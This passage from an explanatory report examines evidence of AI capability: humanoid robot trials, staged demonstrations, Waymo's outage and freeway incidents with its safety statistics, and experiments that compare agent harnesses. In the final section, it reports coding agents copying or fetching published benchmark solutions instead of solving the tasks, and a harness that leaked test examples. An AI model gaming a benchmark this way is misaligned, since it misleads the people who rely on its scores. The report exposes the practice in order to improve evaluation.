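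Another company, PIABOT, says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error, or one task every 12.6 seconds. If errors are independent, a robot with a true error rate of 0.13% would have had a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in a run that long, so the error rate at this station on this day was probably lower. We can't infer from this run what the error rate would be with a different component.

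Both companies are open about how narrow these jobs are. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people, and that adapting to unfamiliar materials is a key unsolved problem. Figure's earlier robots at BMW's factory in South Carolina also did narrow work. They handled more than 90,000 components and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*), or about three parts per car.

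A human shape is supposed to let a robot work wherever people do. This is worth little if the robot stays at a single station, where a purpose-built arm may well be cheaper. The commercial argument for humanoids therefore depends on whether they can change jobs and places without new preparation each time.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested this in September 2026 with Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its humanoid robot. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had the robot tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels there. Figure had collected no training data in these homes and did not adjust the model between them.

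*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 极客公园 (GeekPark), gives the full counts. Figure ran 140 trials of each task. The robot made the bed in 94 (67%), folded the towels in 87 (62%) and tidied up all the toys in 56 (40%), for a total of 237 successes in 420 trials (56%). A comparison model with the same task training, but without Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded in about 9% of trials.

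To pass, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold all four towels and place them in a basket. It failed if it ran out of time or if a person intervened even once for safety. Under these strict rules, a robot can score poorly on a long task even if it handles most items correctly. If all failures came from individual towels and were independent, a 62% success rate on four towels would correspond to about 89% per towel. Under the same assumptions, a 40% success rate on 14 toys would correspond to about 94% per toy.

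Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that Helix 2.5 fails nearly half the time and that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's model completed 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%, but each attempt was a single garment. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, which is still far above Helix's 62%. The tests also used different fabrics and places, so they don't show which robot is better.

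Nikolai Ensslen, another roboticist, went further and said Figure's numbers prove that its method does not generalize at all. His definition requires a robot to succeed every time in a new place. By that standard, many people can't generalize their driving to a foreign city. A robot that succeeds in more than half of its trials in homes it has never entered has clearly carried over something from its training, though that doesn't show it is safe to leave alone with a toddler.

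Figure calls the test *zero-shot*, which usually means succeeding without any examples, but here only the homes and objects were new to the robot. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had trained the robot for each of the three chores with data from other places. The 56% is therefore evidence that the training transfers to new homes, but not that the robot could do a chore it hadn't been trained for, such as cleaning an oven.

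The comparison model behind the 9% figure started from random settings and learned only from the data for the three chores. Helix 02, Figure's previous system, started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The 47-point difference is therefore between a great deal of broad training and none, and another kind of broad training might have closed part of that gap.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports Figure's claim that Helix 2.5, with half the task data, achieved the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at one familiar site. This suggests that better training made up for the loss of site-specific data. But the results come from two different models, so they do not show how much better Helix 2.5 would do in a home where it had practised.

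### How varied training replaces a prepared room

Physical Intelligence had run that missing comparison a year earlier. Its model π0.5 takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The paper *π0.5* (2025) describes versions of the model trained on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so only the variety of locations changed. The researchers then tested the versions in mock homes not included in the training data.

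Performance generally rose with the number of homes the model trained in. After training in 104 other homes, it did these chores in the test homes about as well as a control version that had trained on data from the test homes. Both versions still made mistakes.

If a robot trains in one kitchen, where the drawer handle is always 80 centimetres high and left of the fridge, it can succeed by reaching for that spot. Looking for the handle would work no better there, so training on that kitchen alone does not teach the robot to do so. In a hundred kitchens, handles are at many heights, so reaching for a fixed spot mostly fails, but looking for something that sticks out from a drawer nearly always works. Varied training thus pushes the robot to rely on regularities that most homes share instead of those of one room, though it still depends on the structure of its environment.

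Most of the variety did not come from the robot itself. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, report about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's announcement, shows what happened when the researchers left out one source at a time. The robot had to pick out named objects and put them in the right place:

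| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The fixed arms were light enough to carry from house to house. Leaving out their data lowered performance by 26 percentage points with familiar kinds of object and by 63 with unfamiliar ones. It also shrank the training set, so the loss of variety may not explain the whole drop, but the experiment with locations held the amount of data constant and also found that variety helped. With full training, the robot did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, presumably because the unfamiliar set happened to be easier, so comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

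These percentages aren't directly comparable with Helix 2.5's 56%, because Physical Intelligence gave partial credit. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%, where Figure would have recorded a failure. Most of the tests also took place in mock rooms, but the results were similar in three real homes, with ten trials per task.

Collecting varied data is expensive, and companies look for ways to do it without robots. According to Fox, more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's collection, which grows by 35 minutes of human activity every second. That equals about 2,100 people recording around the clock. For *RDT2*, another robot model, researchers gathered over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device.

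Whether broad training is cheaper than preparing each site depends on the number of sites. If collecting data in one home and retraining the robot cost $5,000, the $3.5 billion that Figure has initially committed to AI infrastructure would pay for doing so in 700,000 homes. A company that hopes to sell millions of robots might sensibly choose broad training, while a factory with one production line would be better off buying a jig.

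### What a demonstration can hide

Most people know these robots from videos, which can easily hide a human operator. A video of a teleoperated robot watering plants is good evidence that its hands and motors can do the job, but the operator supplies the sight and judgement. Rivière and Denain concluded that the plant-watering demonstration of 1X's Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid, did not appear to be autonomous. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, and acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

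People may also do the hard parts before or between the robot's turns. In a Berkeley demonstration, a robot held the planks of an IKEA shelf in place while a human drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot. The cooking robot Zippy grills meat for professional chefs after humans have peeled and cut the ingredients.

Sped-up video can also mislead, since companies often show slow robots at up to ten times their real pace. The routine may also be fixed in advance. According to The Decoder, Figure has said that earlier humanoid displays of jumping and dancing were mostly planned offline and fail if an object shifts. Figure was promoting a competing approach at the time, but the claim fits how scripted machines behave.

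The Helix 2.5 test was much better documented than most, but it was also partly staged. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which staff scatter the objects and a person hands the robot its basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage, which is more than is usual in the industry. But if five minutes is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill more than seven hours, so viewers saw only a selection.

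### Reading deployment records

Commercial deployment avoids many of these problems, because a customer who has to fix a robot's mistakes will notice them. A robot that works full shifts for months can evidently do that job in that place, with whatever help it gets there. Deployment records therefore give a lower limit on the robot's capability, but an upper limit is much harder to get from them.

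Even reliability is difficult to infer. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for Hydrus, an underwater inspection robot, but concluded from its years of commercial use that it must be well above 99% reliable. Commercial use alone doesn't prove this, though it may be true. Suppose a robot saves $20 on each job and each failure costs $100 to fix. The robot saves money overall as long as it fails on fewer than one job in five. If each failure costs $10,000, the limit is one in 500. Customers may therefore use an unreliable robot for years where failures are cheap to fix, but reject a far more reliable one where failures are expensive.

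Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to publicise trials that went badly. A robot with an error rate of 0.1% per task has about a 10% chance of completing 2,283 tasks without a mistake. A company that ran ten such trials and announced only the best would have a 66% chance of being able to report a flawless run. There is no sign that PIABOT did this, but a press report of one trial can't rule it out. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts* notes that buyers will want to see uptime, recovery from errors and consistency across different tasks, which long videos of one job don't provide.

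Firms first put robots at sites where they expect them to work, so a high average success rate partly reflects how well firms choose sites, not only how capable the robots are. As firms move on to harder sites, the average may fall even if the robots improve.

A robot that works in a prepared site may not need the preparation. If floor markers are cheaper than better cameras, a company would install them even for a robot that could find its way without them. Watching the robot work doesn't reveal whether it needs the markers or the company was only saving money. Someone would have to cover the markers and see whether the robot could still find its way, but a warehouse busy filling orders has little reason to run that test.

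## Driverless cars and their operating limits

Power cuts and roadworks remove structure from public roads, which creates natural experiments in how well driverless taxis work without it. California requires operators to report the taxis' miles, collisions and stops, so we know more about these vehicles than about almost any other machine that works among the public. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

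### What a driverless taxi relies on

A car's *operating domain* (engineers usually say "operational design domain") is the set of places, road types, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work or regulators permit it to work. It can be much narrower than a list of cities suggests. Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 but had taken passengers on freeways in only five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

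The cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). A detailed map typically shows the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, so the software mainly has to work out where the car is on the map and what has moved or changed. Traffic law also makes other people easier to predict. But unlike a warehouse operator, Waymo can't keep pedestrians out or control most of the vehicles around its own.

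The cars also get help from three groups of people, according to Brooks. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote assistants look at a car's camera images and send it instructions, for example to ignore the lack of a green light because the power is out. Gig workers close doors that passengers left open, and Waymo pays them around $20 a job through an app called Honk. The car still steers and brakes by itself during remote assistance, unlike in teleoperation, but the assistant supplies some of the judgement.

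In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three. Both figures come from Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, which concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. That conclusion is reasonable for an average day, but it doesn't show that 70 assistants are enough on an unusually difficult day.

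### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers there must treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo designed its cars to do the same, but a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

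Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop the car couldn't end without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to fetch the car in the rest. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative also admitted at a January hearing to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

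The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, which Waymo denies, there would have been about 23 stops per 100 crossings. So the software could usually cross a dark junction, and the bottleneck was the number of people available to confirm the crossings.

Such a bottleneck can form quickly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. If 500 requests arrive each hour, most cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and a car that joins it after one hour waits 30 minutes, even though requests have less than doubled.

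A small team can look after thousands of cars only because the cars usually get into difficulty at different times. If many need help at once, the team can be overwhelmed, as an insurer can be if all the houses it covers are in one valley that floods. The average number of cars per assistant therefore overstates a fleet's independence, because it gives little information about events that affect many cars at once.

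Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden jumps in requests, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Brooks is sceptical, and describes the confirmation step as a debugging feature left over from early testing that the company now seems likely to remove. Removing it would be an improvement if the assistants nearly always approved what the car would have done anyway, but if they often overruled the car, removing it would reduce blocked junctions at the risk of collisions. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the assistants overruled the car. In the same filing, Waymo argued that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the remote help was needed.

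### Roadworks on the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars had driven past ramp closures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars began gradually returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

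On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed part of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 11 November, the DMV barred the cars from California's freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else the same day.

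The November construction incident was a worse kind of failure than the power cut, although nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. During the power cut, the cars mostly stopped at the dark junctions and requested help, which inconvenienced everyone behind them. In November, they drove into an area of the freeway where people were working. Hiring more remote assistants would not necessarily have prevented this, because they can help only if the software detects a problem early enough to contact them. The nurse with the rewrapped tongue depressor had the same difficulty, since nothing looked wrong at the time.

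Several things the cars rely on also fail at once in a closure. The map shows an open ramp, cones contradict the painted lanes, and workers stand where pedestrians normally don't. Waymo knew about the problem and had more than two months to work on it, but according to the DMV, its cars kept entering construction zones after the corrective measures. This is good evidence that roadworks are hard for the current system. It is less clear how hard they are, because calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

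### The crash record

On city streets, the published record strongly favours the cars. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

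Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo chose the method, but it is reasonable. The human figures come from police reports and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%.

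An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered only about 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's cars did worse than people in one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo didn't open its Austin service to the public until 2025, so the Austin sample was probably small.

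Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates that leave out freeways, so it doesn't conflict with the DMV's order. A system can be far safer than people on mapped city streets and still not be ready for a closed ramp at night. Crash statistics also don't count blocked junctions. Brooks reports that Waymo's cars caused jams lasting several hours across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to watch the fireworks.

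Another difficulty is that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Cumulative figures hide recent changes, whether good or bad. Waymo's figure for the reduction in serious crashes was 92% in its update at around 170 million miles, 94% in its June update (Waymo, 2026) and 95% in the latest, but only about a fifth of the miles behind the latest figure were new.

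### When a wider domain shows greater capability

A company can reduce the help its cars need by keeping them on easier roads. It can also open new territory without improving the cars, by hiring more assistants. So neither a low rate of help nor a long list of cities by itself shows that the cars have improved. But if the domain grows while help per mile falls and crashes don't rise, neither easier roads nor extra assistants can explain the combination. Most likely, the system has become more capable, succeeding in more conditions with less support.

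The average rate at which a car needs help can also change because the mix of roads changes. Suppose a car needs help six times per 1,000 miles on city streets and once per 1,000 miles on freeways. If the share of its miles driven on freeways rises from zero to 30%, the average falls from 6 to 4.5 without any improvement in the car. Separate figures for each type of road would solve this.

Driverless operators in California completed about 77,000 trips in January 2024, according to the regulator's data as compiled by Platform Aeronaut, and Waymo alone completed 1.53 million in September 2026. The recent figures for remote assistance are less encouraging. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, unchanged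 from the previous quarter.

The cars needed help more often per ride, rising from about 3.3 stops per 100 rides to 4.0, because they drove many more miles without passengers. Collisions fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The cars therefore seem to have become safer over the summer without becoming more independent, although one quarter is a short time.

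The approved domain was also growing. In August the state regulator approved an expansion that covers 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego, and the number of census tracts in Waymo's filing rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Hubbard rightly calls this "a statement of intent", since the public version of the filing doesn't show the number of trips in each tract. Three months later, the freeway halt reduced the domain in which the cars actually operated.

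### Past forecasts

Carmakers were far too optimistic about how soon they could offer driverless cars. In 2013 Nissan promised to have several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would carry taxi passengers in 2021. General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019, and in April 2019 Tesla's Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis within about a year.

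None of this happened on time. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started a regular service in central San Francisco, but suspended it in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors shut Cruise down a year later. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car right behind.

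Someone who had predicted only that driverless taxis would exist by 2020 would have been right, though, because Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix that October. The carmakers were mainly wrong about how wide the operating domain would be. Brooks recalls that "self-driving" at the time suggested a family car that would take its owner anywhere, with nobody watching from a control room.

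On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than". Their success depends on whether a "driverless" service may use remote help:

| Prediction | No earlier than | If remote help is allowed | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, unless Phoenix's suburbs count | Right |
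| Services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right | Right |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably right | Right so far |
| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Arguably wrong already | Right so far |

A stricter definition of an event can only help someone who predicts that it won't happen before a certain date. If the definition excludes remote help, Waymo's service doesn't count and all four predictions are safe. To his credit, Brooks allowed remote operators when he reviewed the prediction about 50 cities in mid-2026. He still declared it correct 18 months early, because he didn't see how Waymo could go from about ten cities in 2026 to fifty in 2027.

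That is probably right if a city means a metropolitan area. But the 100 biggest US cities include Phoenix suburbs like Mesa and Chandler, and counting each municipality separately would give a higher number that grows faster. Brooks also left the 2032 prediction open. Waymo's passengers can already choose their pickup and drop-off points across much of San Francisco, though the car may stop a short walk away. If the relaxed definition also applied to this prediction, Brooks would have been too pessimistic by several years.

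Brooks has a stake in the strict definition. His company, Robust AI, has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and he contrasts them with Waymo's cars because his robots have no remote operators. However, anyone on site can take hold of a robot and redirect it, so the robots also have human help available.

Reimer sides with the strict definition and told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving." One request for help every 200 miles hardly matters to an investor who wants to know whether a taxi firm can do without a driver in every car, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether the software can replace human judgement. The dispute is mostly about the word "autonomous", and the carmakers' promises fail under either definition. Forecasters can avoid the dispute by stating how much human help they allow.

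Brooks also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area between 2027 and 2031, which would let driverless cars coordinate with one another. Such a ban would fit Gigerenzer's view that people will have to make the world more predictable for machines. Brooks now admits that his prediction was too optimistic, since no city except perhaps Singapore has considered a ban. Waymo's cars instead learned to drive among people, which took a great deal of engineering but did not require any city to change its laws on who may drive.

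### Three numbers to follow

The first thing to track is the size of the domain. Counting cities is a crude measure, and even the published counts differ. In the same week, Aguilar Prieto gave 13 operating areas and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15 metropolitan areas. A better measure would be the share of trips the cars can accept out of all the taxi trips people want in an area, including those at night, in heavy rain or on freeways. The DMV publishes each company's permitted domain in California, but the trip numbers are hidden, so it is impossible to tell how much of that domain the cars use.

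The second is the number of interventions per mile, which Brooks expects to decide whether the business makes money. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is

miles driven per hour × requests per mile × hours per request.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 15,000 miles an hour. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, that is about 73 stops an hour. If each took an assistant five minutes, six assistants would be busy on average. If the cars needed help half as often, the same six could look after twice as many cars.

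The peak rate of stops matters as well as the average. During the power cut, cars in a third of one city made about 145 stops an hour, twice the later average for all of California, although the two counts may define a stop slightly differently. In January, Waymo was still claiming that such data in its quarterly reports were confidential, but forecasters can now follow the quarterly average. A count of long stops may miss other human help, such as short requests and visits by gig workers.

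The third number is the time needed to open a new city. If most of what the system learned in Phoenix also works in Denver, each new city should need less mapping, testing and local fixes than the one before. Companies announce openings, but no regular data series tracks how long each one took, and the announcements are easy to misread. Waymo went from five major cities in 2025 to 13 operating areas by mid-November 2026, or roughly one new area every six weeks. If it was preparing eight areas in parallel, each may still have taken a year.

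Permits add delays unrelated to the car. California's DMV approved Waymo's larger operating domain on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's application to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services. The commission's reply, CPUC (2026), is dated 14 August 2026. A forecaster who counted those nine months as engineering time would underrate the system. The useful figure is the time from the first mapping drive to the first day the cars could have carried passengers safely without a driver.

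## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

To test how much the harness affects a software agent's performance, researchers can run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. If they repeat the runs often enough, any difference in scores that persists must come from the harness. Several teams did this in 2026. Some concluded that the harness hardly matters, and others that it can matter more than the model. They disagreed largely because they compared different models and harnesses.

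### What a harness decides at each step

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. C builds the text that the model sees next, U carries out the model's reply and updates the state of the task, and T ends the run. If s is the current state, including the history, the files and the remaining budget, the harness repeats

c = C(s), a = the model's reply to c, new s = U(s, a)

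until T calls a halt.

In one kind of task in their study, the model has to find a fact, such as a drug dose, in a patient's record of 70 to 100 conversations. The record is longer than the model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once, so C has to select what to show, summarise or drop. If the model mistypes a search command, U may return a helpful error message, a confusing one or nothing. If the model stops without writing down an answer, T may end the run or let it continue. None of this takes medical knowledge, but a bad choice at any of these points can make the model fail a task it could have solved.

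Wang and colleagues found that harnesses differed mainly in how often the model delivered any answer. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points, but the share of runs that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points. The ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

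A harness can be small. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Published scores for mini-SWE-agent are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times its size, though the models and dates differ.

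A part of a harness matters only when a task needs it. Wang and colleagues built a test harness with a deliberately small context window and switched off the summaries that replace old history when the window fills up. In browser tasks, 67 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 72 runs then ran out of room, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. But the five ordinary harnesses, which had full-sized windows, summarised history in only 2 to 5% of runs.

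### Splitting up the variation in scores

To measure the influence of whole harnesses, Wang and colleagues used a *factorial design*, which means that they ran every model in every harness. Five models, five harnesses, 107 medical tasks and three repeats of everything made 8,025 runs. They could then write each average score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation.

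The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all harnesses and the overall average, and the harness effect is the same difference for a harness's average across all models. The *interaction* is any further effect specific to one pairing, such as when a harness helps one model but hurts another. We need repeated runs of each pairing to tell an interaction from luck.

Squaring each part and adding up over all runs gives four sums of squares, SS_M, SS_H, SS_MH and SS_E, for the model, the harness, the interaction and the repeats. Together they make up the total, SS_T. Wang and colleagues define

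harness share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T.

On average over four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeat runs for 18%. The harness and the interaction together therefore accounted for 24%. Their combined share reached 40% on the long patient records, where a harness has most to manage. In another group of tasks, which the models rarely solved, differences between repeat runs accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

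The interaction counts towards the harness share because changing the harness while keeping the model reveals it, but changing the model while keeping the harness reveals it just as much. A model share defined in the same way would therefore also include the interaction. It would be 70%, and the two shares plus the noise would add up to 112% because the interaction is counted twice. So a harness share of 24% doesn't mean that the model is responsible for the other 76%.

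### How the choice of models changes the answer

A small invented example shows how the formula behaves. Suppose two models have these scores, with no luck involved:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Average | 55 | 67 | 61 |

The model averages are each 11 points from the overall average of 61, and there are four scores, so SS_M = 4 × 11² = 484. The harness averages are each 6 points from it, so SS_H = 4 × 6² = 144. Harness 2 raises model 1's score by 20 points but model 2's by only 4, which leaves a deviation of 4 in every cell and an interaction sum of squares of 4 × 4² = 64. The total is 692, and the harness share, including the interaction, is (144 + 64) / 692, or 30%.

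Adding a weak model that scores 5 and 9 raises the harness and interaction sums together only from 208 to 216, but it raises the model sum from 484 to 4,372. The harness share falls to 216 / 4,588, or about 5%, because the experiment now includes a model that scores poorly in both harnesses. Model 1 still gains 20 points from the better harness.

Something similar happened in the medical study, where Wang and colleagues compared how much scores on the long patient records varied between harnesses with how much they varied between models. The harness had less influence than the model across all five models (a ratio of 0.64), but more across only the three that they present as the main ones (1.45).

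The harness share depends just as much on which harnesses are included. Adding a broken harness in which models 1 and 2 both score zero raises the share from 30% to 94%. Real experiments contain harnesses that are nearly as bad. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower figure would blame the harness for a low score caused by the poor connection.

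### Why the published figures disagree

One of the lowest estimates of the harness's contribution comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The study used the test platform Corral to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses. It included more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. In the study's statistical model of success, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%.

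A low figure is unsurprising because both harnesses were plain loops and the models were very unequal. In one field, their measured reasoning ability differed by more than five standard units. The researchers conclude that better harnesses can't fix the models' poor scientific reasoning, but two harnesses are weak evidence for that. They got better evidence from another experiment, in which they pasted steps from earlier successful runs into a new run. One or two such steps improved the results in routine work, but on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

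*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model in long tasks. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

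Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. This makes the claim easier to defend but less surprising, because if the models score almost the same, most of the variation has to come from something else. The claim is still useful to a company choosing among the current leading models, because the company might gain more from a better harness than from switching models. The choice of model would usually matter more in a comparison of models from different years, whose scores are much further apart.

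In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem at first sight to find almost no influence from the model or the harness. They ran three models in three harnesses on 642 repaired tasks from the same benchmark, with one counted attempt at each task. The task accounted for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs that none of these explained.

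These percentages are small because they describe variance in individual passes and failures rather than in average scores. Suppose one model passes 90% of tasks and another 94%. The weaker model fails much more often, but the difference between the models accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in individual results. Most of the rest comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the luck.

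We can do the same with Dan and colleagues' nine average scores:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness share calculated from this table is 20%, close to the 24% in the medical study. Without Inkling, the weakest of the three models, it would be 67%. The higher figure is not very reliable, because the remaining differences are at most 1.7 points and each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4. Still, the same data can give 0.3%, 20% or 67%, depending on the unit and the models included.

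### Harnesses that let the answers in

A harness may also raise a score by giving the model access to the solution. SWE-bench Pro consists of real problems from public software projects, so the fixes are available on GitHub. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those after they blocked GitHub. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. A comparison between a harness with web tools and one without can therefore measure access to the answers.

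*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder version of the problem, in which one harness for a customer-service benchmark included actual test examples in its prompts. The project, which aims to standardize agent evaluation, made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The researchers discovered the problem only after the runs and excluded that harness.

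Most of the benchmarks had only one harness, so the project isn't a full factorial experiment. Where the researchers could compare harnesses, those built for the benchmark usually did better than a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, so ranking the models in only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company.

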